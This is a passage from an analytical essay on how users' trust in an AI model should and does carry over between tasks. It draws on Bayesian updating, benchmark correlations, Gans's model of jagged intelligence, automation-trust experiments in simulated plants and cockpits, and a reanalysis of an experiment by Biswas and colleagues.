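Say the user expects 70% on both tasks, with equal spreads, and A turns out to be 90%. If r is 0, their estimate for B stays at 70%. If r is 0.3, it rises to 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 76%, and if r is 1, it rises to 90%. If A instead turns out to be 50% and r is 0.3, the estimate for B falls to 64%. Some carry-over is therefore rational unless the two abilities are unrelated. Biswas and colleagues assume they are unrelated when they treat full resetting as the rational benchmark.

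In this formula, performance on one task changes trust in another only if it differs from what the user expected. A student who expected 95% accuracy on grammar and sees 95% has no reason to trust the assistant's travel plans any more or less, however high r is. Since most people now expect a chatbot to write grammatical sentences, good grammar should rarely raise their trust in it on other tasks.

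A weak correlation also leaves the user nearly as uncertain about B as before. Learning how well the assistant does on A multiplies the spread of B by √(1 − r²). If r is 0.3, a spread of 10 points shrinks only to about 9.5, so the new estimate of 76% is almost as uncertain as the old 70%. If r is 0.8, the spread shrinks to 6.

Whether the new estimate should change what the user does depends on how well they would do alone. Someone who gets 60% of B right would have relied on the assistant at 70% anyway. Someone who gets 73% right should start relying on it only after learning about A. (The formula is an approximation, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a bell curve has no upper limit. It works worst near 0% and 100%.)

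### A few good answers justify a smaller shift

So far the user has learned the assistant's exact accuracy on A, but in practice they see a limited number of answers, some of them right by luck. To allow for this, we multiply the shift by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = s² / (s² + p(1 − p)/n),

where s is the spread of the user's belief about A, p is the accuracy they expected and n is the number of answers they have checked. With a spread of 10 points and an expected accuracy of 70%, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.21/n). The user needs 21 answers before the weight reaches one half.

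| Answers checked on A, 90% of them right | Estimate for A | Estimate for B if r = 0.3 | Estimate for B if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.5% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| So many that A is certain | 90% | 76% | 90% |

After seeing nine right answers out of ten, a user with r at 0.3 should raise their estimate for B by only about two points, and a single impressive answer justifies almost no change.

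The same arithmetic shows how fast carry-over should fade once the user has results on B. Suppose one user starts B expecting 76% of answers to be right, because of experience with A, and another expects 70%. If both then see the assistant get 40% of B right, the gap between their estimates shrinks from six points to about four after ten answers and about one after a hundred. A gap still at six points after a hundred answers would be a sign of error, even if the original shift was reasonable.

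### Which correlation should the user have in mind?

Researchers have measured how closely AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, and their figures might serve as estimates of r. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard, with every pair positively correlated. If r were 0.73, the user who expected 70% and found 90% on A should expect almost 85% on B.

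That would be right for a user who doesn't know whether they have an old, weak model or a new, strong one, because good work on A would suggest a strong one. But r has to reflect the range of models the user might have, and most users know that theirs is recent. Correlations tend to be lower among models of similar ability, as the earlier formula showed, and Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates affects its figures.

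Attempts to remove this effect lower the figures, though it is unclear by how much. When Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the share of common variation that one general factor explained fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true drop may be zero. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. For our user, that drop in correlation would lower the estimate for B from about 83% to about 80%. For someone choosing between recent models, a correlation of about 0.5 seems a more sensible starting point than 0.8, and the correlation may be lower still among the few best models.

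Knowing the correlation, r, does not help much if the user is wrong about the average score on the second task. In the earlier table of four invented models, grammar scores averaged 80%, travel scores averaged 25%, and r was 1. A user who knows r and both averages and sees a model score 95% on grammar should expect 25 + 15 = 40% on travel, which is exactly right. Another user may know r but not know that AI in general is bad at the travel task. If they assume that travel scores also average 80%, they will expect 95%, which is 55 percentage points too high.

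Prediction from one task to another can work very well with good information about how models do on average. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method uses a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of about 4 points. When they tested it on 27 models using only data from before each model's release, the median error was still below 5 points. This is far better than a user could do by guessing, but the method relies on other models' scores on each benchmark, which someone who has used one assistant for a few weeks does not know.

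This may explain an apparent conflict with *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026), which argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark data if the claim is about how models compare with one another, but it is more plausible if the claim is about a user who sees only one assistant and guesses the missing averages from experience with people.

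Trust should also carry over less when the user is unsure how easy A is. Suppose they are as unsure about that as about the assistant's general ability, and nothing else affects the score. If the assistant scores 20 points higher than expected on A, the user should attribute 10 points to A being easier than expected and 10 to the assistant being better than expected, so their estimate for B should rise by only 10 points. If they are also unsure how easy B is, that estimate should still rise by 10 points, but they should be less confident in it.

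Correlations between benchmarks also may not apply to unusual requests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two reasons why scores rise together. One general ability may help with everything, or developers may be improving many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both cases. But if developers are improving separate skills, success on popular tasks would be weak evidence of how well the model handles a request that nobody trained it for, and the measured r would overstate the correlation between the two.

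Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate skills. After it accounted for general capability, the main remaining difference was that Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern was borderline statistically significant, and the models tested are now old.

### Gans's model: tasks on a line

The correlation benchmark takes r as given, whereas *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an account of why an assistant succeeds on one task and fails on a similar one.

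In this model every task is a point x on a line, and its correct answer is a number, Y(x). The answer follows Brownian motion as x changes. The difference between the answers to two tasks averages zero, and its variance equals the distance between the tasks, so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers.

The assistant has the correct answer only at certain points. These known points lie at random along the line, with an average of λ of them per unit of length, so the average gap between neighbours is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the assistant draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off its estimate. If the gap runs from a to b, the expected squared error of that estimate is

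σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error, σ²(x), is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 at one unit from the edge and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5.

The benefit of relying on the assistant for task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q.

A perfect answer is worth 1, and managing without the assistant is worth 0. The user's tolerance of error, q, is the value of σ²(x) at which using the assistant is no better than managing without it. It is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. If q is 1, relying on the assistant is worth 0.125 one unit into the gap of length 8, and −1 in the middle.

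### Why a random task tends to fall in a large gap

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose its spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. The average span is 5 metres, but for someone crossing the bridge, 80% of the walk is on the long spans. Averaged over the whole walk, the length of the span they are on is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

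A task placed at random on the line is more likely to fall in a large gap than a small one, because a large gap takes up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are also random, the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, twice the average across all gaps. A test that took one task from each gap would therefore underestimate the average error by half.

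Making the assistant better does not remove the imbalance. If engineers doubled the number of pylons so that the spans became 1 and 4 metres, the walker would be safer but would still spend 80% of the way on the longer spans. In the model, a higher λ shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion, so failures become smaller on average but remain just as unevenly distributed.

### Blind and selective reliance

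Gans first considers a user who can't see σ²(x) and so must rely on the assistant for every task or for none. Within a gap, σ²(x) averages one sixth of the gap's length. A random task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, so the average error over all tasks is (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

Gans then defines R as the user's tolerance divided by this average error, which gives R = 3λq. Blind reliance is worth 1 − 1/R per task on average, so it is worthwhile only if R is above 1, meaning the user can tolerate more than the average error.

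A selective user sees σ²(x) before deciding whether to rely on the assistant, and relies on it only where U(x) is at least zero. The table shows the results of Gans's formulas for three values of R.

| R | Average value of blind reliance | Average value of selective reliance | Share of tasks the selective user hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 88% |

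When R is 1, an assistant that is worthless on average is still worth using for 61% of tasks. A blind user gets both the gains on those tasks and the losses on the other 39%, which cancel out. When R is 0.5, a sensible blind user would stop using the assistant and get 0, missing the gains on the third of tasks where it helps. As R rises, telling tasks apart becomes less valuable because fewer of them are worth avoiding.

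### Carry-over in Gans's model

In this model, how far trust should carry over depends on what the user knows about λ. Two tasks a distance d apart lie in the same gap with probability e^(−λd), which is 37% at a distance of one average gap and 5% at three. A user who knows λ, perhaps from published benchmarks, should therefore learn a lot from success on a very similar task and almost nothing from success on a distant one.

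For a user who doesn't know λ, though, each success is evidence that known points are dense everywhere, so it should raise their trust a little even on distant tasks. General ability carries over in the same way in the correlation benchmark.

In Gans's account of how users learn where an assistant is reliable, they update their beliefs by essentially the same rule as in the correlation benchmark, including the smaller shift for noisy observations. But the correlation now depends on how similar the user thinks two tasks are. Under this rule, a user who thinks a legal summary and a legal citation are nearly the same task will carry over a lot of trust from one to the other, even if the assistant's accuracy on the two is unrelated.

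Gans also studies users who think a result on one task is no evidence about sufficiently different tasks, and who use the assistant only where they believe it is safe. They don't benefit from improvements on other tasks unless they try the assistant there, so too little carry-over can also leave users worse off. Improvements near the edge of what they already use it for are more likely to benefit them, because better results there raise their trust in the assistant on neighbouring tasks.

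### How realistic are the assumptions?

Real tasks differ in many ways, such as subject, length and language, so placing them on a single line is a drastic simplification. Gans shows that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, because a random task is still more likely to fall in a large empty region than a small one. The exact doubling may not hold, and the values in the table do not, because they depend on the tasks lying on a line and the known points being random.

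An assistant's strengths and weaknesses probably don't fall at random, because developers choose what to train. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that some training after the initial stage may make a model's abilities more uneven by improving it on specific goals. They calculate that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored about two standard deviations above the human expert average on a mathematics competition and about one below the human average on visual puzzles. If developers concentrate on certain kinds of task, such as those a program can check, the weaknesses are partly predictable. A user could avoid many of them by learning a few broad categories instead of testing every task.

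The model also assumes that users' tasks arrive evenly along the line, and the inspection paradox depends on this. Suppose the developer trained the assistant mainly on the most common requests, so that 80% of requests fall on the bridge's short spans. The average span under the walker is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, below the ordinary average of 5. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), another version of the paper, drops the claim that users always do worse than a benchmark suggests. They do worse exactly when the tasks they bring most often are the ones the system handles worst. Someone with common requests may therefore find an assistant more reliable than its benchmark scores, while a specialist may find it less reliable.

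The selective user is an ideal, because nobody sees σ²(x) directly. Gans notes that a noisy signal of reliability would give results between those of selective and blind reliance, depending on how noisy it is. The table's two value columns are best read as the limits for a real user who knows something about where the assistant fails. A user with a misleading signal could do worse than both limits, for example if they mistake fluent writing for accuracy and rely on the assistant mainly in the large gaps.

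Finally, the model sets the value of managing without the assistant to 0 on every task, as if the user were equally capable at everything, but people's abilities vary between tasks too. A programmer with no medical training might sensibly reject an assistant's code and accept its explanation of a rash, even if σ²(x) were the same for both.

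## Does a fault in one function lower trust in the others?

The correlation benchmark shows how much carry-over would be reasonable for a given user. Researchers can measure how much actually happens by making one function of a system fail while the others keep working. Psychologists ran such experiments on simulated factories and cockpits long before today's chatbots existed, and their results conflict.

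### A pump and a valve

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with operators of a simulated industrial plant. When one function of an automatic component was faulty, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on how well the plant ran.

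Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation for two replications. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. A pump moves raw milk to a heater, and a valve then sends it to the output if it is between 70 and 85°C, back to the start if it is too cold, or to waste if it has burned. The pump may not deliver the flow the operator asked for, and its display may not show the true flow.

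The evidence that distrust does not spread to independent components is weak. Lee reports that the original study tested six male engineering students and found no significant effect for the valve. Each operator completed many runs, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but a within-person comparison of six people would still usually miss a medium-sized effect. Lee's replications can't resolve this because their questionnaires covered only the pump.

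Evidence is mixed on whether a fault in one of the pump's functions lowers trust in another. Lee introduced errors into the pump's flow, its display or both. In the first replication, with usable data from nine students, overall trust in the pump averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it was randomly wrong. But when students rated the pump's control and its display separately, neither rating changed significantly. In the second replication, with usable data from ten engineering students, random display errors lowered trust in both the display and the control.

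Even the second result may not be a case of distrust spreading. An operator who sets a pump to one flow rate and sees another on the display can't easily tell which is wrong, so it is reasonable to doubt both. Chatbot users can face the same problem. If an assistant summarizes a spreadsheet and gives the wrong total, it may have misread the data or added it up wrongly, so the user has some reason to trust it less at both tasks.

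(FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of Muir and Moray's study. That failure concerned how trust develops with experience, not whether it spreads between components.)

Two other studies of a simulated pasteurisation plant, by Lee and Moray in 1992 and 1994, also found that people could lose trust in one subsystem without their trust in the others changing. One of the three subsystems occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes both studies in a review of earlier work.

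### Several gauges, one faulty aid

Later experiments with cockpit gauges mostly found system-wide trust, rather than the component-specific trust found in the pasteurisation studies. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while carrying out a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall judgement of reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

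In a two-gauge experiment, the faulty aid is half of the system, so later experiments used more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but their rate of agreement with the aids showed that they still followed a largely system-wide strategy. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were perfect. The faulty aid still affected how people used the others.

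Suppose users really did average the reliability of all the aids and apply the result to each one.

| Gauges | Reliability of the faulty aid | Average of all aids | Trust in each perfect aid is too low by | Trust in the faulty aid is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 70% | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 70% | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

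Researchers usually describe system-wide trust as distrust spreading from the faulty part to the working ones. But if people averaged their trust across all the parts, then in a system with many good parts they would overtrust the bad one more than they would undertrust the good ones. The main danger with an assistant that does most things well would then be that users rely on it for the few things it does badly.

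A fault in one function probably doesn't lower trust in all functions equally. In a drone experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, feedback on every component stopped participants from trusting all of them equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. More generally, they say working parts lose less trust than the faulty one. We can measure how far the loss spreads by dividing the loss of trust in a working part by the loss in the faulty part. If trust in the faulty part falls by 30 points and trust in the others by 10, the ratio is one third. The ratio is 0 if trust is purely component-specific and 1 if it is purely system-wide. Lopez and colleagues count any contamination as system-wide trust, so their label covers every ratio above 0.

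The type of error matters too. An aid can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Tunstall and colleagues measured compliance, which means acting when an aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which here means leaving a gauge alone when its aid is silent. The effects of both errors spread to the perfect aids, but the effects of false alarms spread more on both measures.

One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who responds to a false alarm finds a normal gauge, but may never learn about a miss. If so, many of a chatbot's errors will not lower trust in any of its functions, because the user never discovers them.

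It's less clear whether the participants were making a mistake. Aids that look alike and do the same job could well share a manufacturer and its faults, so someone who knows nothing else about them should trust the rest a little less after one fails. This justification is weaker in the experiment by Geels and colleagues, at least if they told participants how reliable each aid was. Lopez and colleagues suggest instead that time pressure or a second task left people in many of these studies little freedom to treat each aid differently. Using one rule for every gauge saves effort. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-gauge experiment that had similar results without a second task.

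According to Lopez and colleagues, people who follow this strategy, whatever its cause, respond more slowly, perform worse and spend more time checking parts that work.

### Oxygen masks and the airline's chief executive

In Winter, Rice and Reid's *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, participants imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, then rated their trust in the masks and in four unrelated devices (the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen). The researchers report that these participants trusted all five less than a control group did, whose flight had no such failure.

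Rice and colleagues repeated this with 94 Americans, then gave 120 others a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. People who read about the faulty light reported less trust in the car's automation, which included cruise control, the backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. After setting aside variation that other factors explained, the failure explained 37% of the variation in trust in the aeroplane study and 33% in the car study (a measure called partial eta squared). Both figures include ratings of the device that failed, so they overstate how far distrust spread.

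Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, avoided this problem by also analysing their results without the failed device. They gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 online participants, half from India and half from the United States. Participants rated five devices, as well as the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive, on a scale from −3 to +3. With the masks left out, the failure still lowered trust in the other devices and in the people. It explained 17.9% of the variation, which converts roughly to a d of about 0.9, a large effect.

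A change of mood may explain part of this. The failure made participants feel much worse about the flight, especially the Americans, whose feelings averaged −1.30 with the failure and 1.16 without it. Among the Indian participants, these feelings statistically accounted for about half of the failure's effect on trust in the other devices. But the same questionnaire measured both feelings and trust, so losing trust could also have made people feel worse.

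Rice and colleagues found that people who said they felt negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. This negative feeling accounted for 21% of the variation in the loss of trust in the aeroplane study and 18% in the car study. No other personal characteristic the researchers examined was a significant predictor. These figures may be too high, because the researchers chose the best of at least twelve predictors using only about 50 people in one study and 60 in the other.

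Participants were rating an imaginary flight and had never seen the landing gear work or fail, so the news about the masks was most of the information they had. Their ratings can show what people infer from a failure when they know almost nothing else. Trusting the other equipment less is also partly reasonable, because equipment on an airliner should almost never fail and a fault in the masks is some evidence of poor maintenance elsewhere. The fault is certainly relevant to trust in the maintenance manager.

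Such a rating can't show how people would behave. A passenger can't switch off the autopilot, and participants faced no consequences for trusting the wrong device. They also rated a list of devices straight after reading about a failure, which may have suggested that the failure should affect their ratings. They had no chance to learn from later successes, so their loss of trust might not have lasted.

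### One voice or four

An experiment by Lopez and colleagues is closer to how people use an assistant. They had 82 undergraduates use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. In every trial, participants could set each room's lights themselves with a slider or have a voice assistant do it, which then announced whether it had succeeded. Half of the participants had one assistant for the whole house, while the others had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

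The automation in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked perfectly in the other three rooms. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block of trials. The table gives averages from Lopez and colleagues' results, combining the three reliable rooms.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
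|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living-room jobs handed over | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Other jobs handed over | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust changed in every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the three reliable rooms rose. If distrust of the living room had spread to them, trust in those rooms would have fallen, as it did in the gauge experiments.

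The one-voice group also ended up with the largest trust gap between rooms, trusting the reliable rooms 44 points more than the living room, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. Since the reliable rooms never failed, the one-voice group had better resolution. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these users may simply have been calibrating their trust, but favor the system-wide explanation because trust in unchanged rooms shifted when another room got worse.

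Contrast could be one reason for the rise. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a reliable subsystem seemed more trustworthy when paired with an unreliable one. People who hear the same voice fail in the living room may be more likely to notice how reliably it works in the kitchen.

Another possibility is that participants were still learning. In the first block, they handed over each room's lights only about four times, and their trust in automation that had never failed was below 50. The experiment had no group for which all four rooms stayed reliable, so we don't know how much trust would have risen with more successes alone. The four-voice group also saw more successes but didn't gain trust, which counts against this explanation. However, they saw fewer successes than the one-voice group. Participants heard the assistant's report only when they had given it the job, and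 in the second block the four-voice group handed over each reliable room about 17 times on average, compared with about 24 times for the one-voice group.

Lopez and colleagues rule out such differences in exposure because the number of voices had no significant effect on use. But average use of the reliable rooms rose by 17 percentage points with one voice and fell slightly with four, much like trust. People varied so much in how often they used the automation that a sample of 82 could easily miss a real difference.

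A chatbot resembles the one-voice condition because it uses the same name and manner for every request. If the result applies to chatbots, a failure at one task need not lower trust in the rest, and might help users notice what the assistant does well. But the voice assistant made its successes and failures unusually easy to compare. It admitted each failure and named the room, whereas a chatbot often does not report its failures. The four jobs were also identical apart from the room, and participants were highly confident that they could do them unaided, neither of which is true for a user who asks one chatbot about grammar and a rash.

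### What do people count as one system?

In the milk plant, distrust of the pump doesn't seem to have spread beyond it, but distrust of one gauge's aid seems to have spread to the aids for seven other gauges. A pump and a valve do different jobs, while the gauges' aids all did the same one. This fits the idea that people group parts by function, though the studies differed in many other ways.

Experience with a system may affect whether a fault in one function lowers trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues know of only three studies of this question that lasted several days, and all three found component-specific trust. In most of the others, participants used the system briefly and had little or no previous experience of it. People who use a chatbot daily for months may therefore learn to tell its functions apart better than the gauge experiments suggest. To do so, they also need to find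 out when the chatbot was wrong. Operators of a simulated plant can often see such errors from the plant's output.

Looks appear to matter less. In one study that Lopez and colleagues describe, participants worked with four drones to identify targets. Half the participants had drones that looked alike, and the other half had drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust was system-wide in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each drone as just another drone. Similarly, a bad answer from one company's chatbot could lower trust in all chatbots. That is a conjecture, and Muir and Moray's finding that distrust did not spread to other systems counts against it.

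Mehta and Rice's participants apparently grouped an airline's oxygen masks with its chief executive, even though the two have nothing in common except the airline. People may therefore group things by who is responsible for them as well as by what they do. By that reasoning, a chatbot's functions belong together even when the tasks are unrelated, because one company made them all.

Robot swarms are an unusual case because their parts work as a unit, with each robot coordinating its movements with those of its nearest neighbours. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, varied how many of a swarm's robots were degraded and asked online participants how willing they would be to rely on the swarm. Willingness fell as degradation increased, even after the researchers controlled for how well the swarm found its targets. Participants also thought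 that more degraded swarms were worse at finding targets and explored terrain less efficiently.

This result doesn't show that distrust spread to the healthy robots, although Capiola and colleagues take it as support for system-wide trust. Their participants rated the swarm as a whole, and someone who distrusts only the broken robots would also trust a swarm less when more of its robots are broken. Trusting a whole system less can be the right response when its parts depend on one another. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works, so operators should stop using all of them once one fails.

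Requests to a chatbot can depend on one another in this way too. If an assistant misreads the figures in a report, its chart and summary of those figures will also be wrong, however good it is at drawing and writing. A user who asks it to fix the grammar in an unrelated letter has much less reason to worry. But a chat window looks the same for every request, so after a failure users have to decide for themselves whether the assistant is bad at reading tables, bad with numbers or bad in general.

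## Do users carry beliefs about accuracy from one task to the next?

Pumps and gauges are parts of machines built for one purpose, but Biswas and colleagues have come closest to testing a general-purpose assistant, by having 240 American adults work with one simulated AI on three unrelated tasks. They conclude that people carry beliefs about the AI's accuracy from each task to the next, and that doing so is irrational. Their data support some carry-over, though probably less than the headline figure suggests, and don't show that it was irrational.

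### One assistant, three tasks

Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day itineraries, and used everyday knowledge to answer questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, for a total of 7,200 trials. For each item, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own, if they had given one.

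The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the itineraries and 90% of the visual questions. They randomly assigned participants to the six possible task orders, so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

Scripting the chatbot made the results much easier to interpret, because a live chatbot's accuracy would have varied with the wording of each request. But it also produced an AI that judged only 30% of sentences correctly, which is worse than guessing whether each one was correct or incorrect. Biswas and colleagues based the order of the three levels on benchmark results, but anyone who expected a chatbot to be good at grammar was probably surprised. People have more reason to carry over beliefs from surprising results than from expected ones, so an ordinary assistant may produce less carry-over.

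### How large was the carry-over?

Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right, both before each task (the prior) and after every item (the posterior). They then tested whether the last posterior in one task predicted the prior in the next. Each participant moved to a new task twice, which gives 480 pairs of ratings.

In the preregistered main analysis, the slope was 0.296 (95% confidence interval about 0.21 to 0.38). A participant who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate than another participant did tended to start the next task about 3 points higher. A slope of 0 would mean that people reset their beliefs completely, and a slope of 1 that they carried over the whole difference.

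The paper and its appendix contain five other versions of this analysis. All six control for which task the participant was starting and whether it was their second or third task. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Model | Slope for previous belief | Slope for previous accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, with a personal baseline for each participant | 0.296 (0.043) | not included |
| Main analysis plus AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking | 0.297 (0.040) | not included |
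| Pooled, with no personal baselines | 0.432 (0.045) | not included |
| Pooled, with belief and accuracy together | 0.425 (0.046) | 0.018 (0.024) |
| Personal baselines, accuracy only | not included | 0.088 (0.023) |
| Each participant compared only with themselves | 0.041 (0.050) | not included |

The slope for previous belief ranges from 0.04 to 0.43, depending mainly on how the model treats lasting differences between people.

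### How much of it is personal optimism?

Suppose an optimist ends the grammar task believing that the AI is 60% accurate and starts the travel-planning task believing it is 80% accurate. A sceptic ends the grammar task at 30% and starts travel planning at 70%. Their final grammar beliefs differ by 30 points and their first travel beliefs by 10, so the slope of travel belief on grammar belief is 0.33. Yet the optimist might still have started travel planning at 80%, and the sceptic at 70%, if neither had done the grammar task.

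Biswas and colleagues' own results show that lasting differences of this kind exist. Before the experiment, participants filled in a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Each extra point went with a prior 8.43 points higher, so people who scored 2 and 4 would differ by about 17 points. AI literacy had a separate effect of 2.27 points per scale point, and the effect of general trust fell to 7.29 when the model included both. (More AI-literate people were therefore more optimistic, which doesn't tell us whether they were better calibrated.)

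The researchers checked whether personal traits explained the carry-over by adding AI literacy and need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking) to the model, and the slope barely changed. But they left out general trust in automation, the trait that predicted priors most strongly.

The main analysis gives each participant a personal baseline, which is why its slope is lower than the pooled one. These baselines only partly correct for differences in people's general optimism, because the model treats them as unrelated to people's previous beliefs, while optimists tend to be high on both. The slope of 0.296 therefore probably overestimates the effect of experience with one task on belief about the next.

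Comparing each participant only with themselves entirely removes the effect of lasting optimism. This model tests whether participants whose belief in the AI's accuracy was higher at the end of their second task than at the end of their first also had a higher belief at the start of their third task than at the start of their second. The slope was 0.041 (95% interval about −0.06 to 0.14), which is not significantly different from zero. Biswas and colleagues include this result in the appendix but don't discuss it in the main text.

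This comparison errs in the other direction and understates carry-over, so it doesn't show that there was none. A participant might happen to start the second task unusually hopeful, for reasons unrelated to the first, and would then probably end it fairly hopeful too. If they start the third task at their usual level, a high start has followed a lower ending and a lower start has followed a high ending, which looks like negative carry-over. With only two moves per person, this bias can be large. The true slope for an individual is probably between 0.04 and 0.30.

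### The part the experimenters controlled

The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy and randomised which task each person did first, so optimists were as likely as sceptics to have just seen the AI do badly. The effect of the AI's accuracy on the previous task is therefore better evidence of carry-over than the effect of the person's previous belief.

Biswas and colleagues report that accuracy had no significant effect (slope 0.018) when they substituted it for participants' beliefs, but the appendix shows that the model contained both. If the AI's accuracy changes what people believe at the end of one task, and that belief affects where they start the next, accuracy should have little effect in a model that already includes the belief. The small slope is therefore what we would expect if beliefs carry over in this way.

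With accuracy alone in the model, its slope was 0.088 and clearly significant. The researchers also report this and infer that accuracy matters only by shaping belief. If accuracy is measured in percentage points like the beliefs, as the small standard error implies, people who had just used the AI at 90% accuracy started the next task with beliefs about its accuracy 5.3 points higher (0.088 × 60) than people who had just used it at 30%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 8 points.

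We can turn this into a slope if we know how far the two experiences moved people's beliefs. Suppose participants' beliefs were 30 points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% task. Then about 5.3 / 30, or 18%, of the difference carried over. The share would be 26% if the difference were 20 points, and 13% if it were 40. All three figures fall between the estimates from the two models that try to remove optimism.

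Even 5.3 points may understate how much people's beliefs about accuracy carry over from their first task to their second, because half of the data comes from third tasks. Everyone who did travel planning last, for example, had already done both grammar and visual questions, and only the order differed. The third-task data can therefore show only whether the most recent task counts for more than the earlier one. Users who gave both tasks equal weight would show no effect there, even if they carried over a great deal. Analyzing only second tasks would avoid this problem but would halve the number of observations.

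### Was it a mistake?

Resetting fully between tasks is rational only for someone who thinks the AI's abilities on them are unrelated, and nobody told the participants that they were. The user from the earlier calculation expects 70% accuracy with a spread of 10 points and thinks the correlation between two tasks is 0.3. This user should give ten answers a weight of about 0.32, so after seeing 90% rather than 30% of them right, they should start the next task 60 × 0.32 × 0.3 = 5.8 points higher. The participants' shift of 5.3 points is close to that, so it looks reasonable if they held similar beliefs. Someone who thought the correlation was 0.6 should have shifted twice as much, so people who thought the AI had one general level of ability may have carried over too little.

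This doesn't show that participants reasoned well, because we don't know what correlation they assumed or how firmly they held their initial beliefs.

### Accuracy and task type went together

The AI was always bad at grammar and always good at visual questions, so no analysis can fully separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the task. Failing at grammar may have damaged trust more than failing at travel planning would have, perhaps because people think of grammar as easy for a computer. The experiment also can't show whether failure carries over more strongly than success, because every participant who saw mostly failure saw it on grammar.

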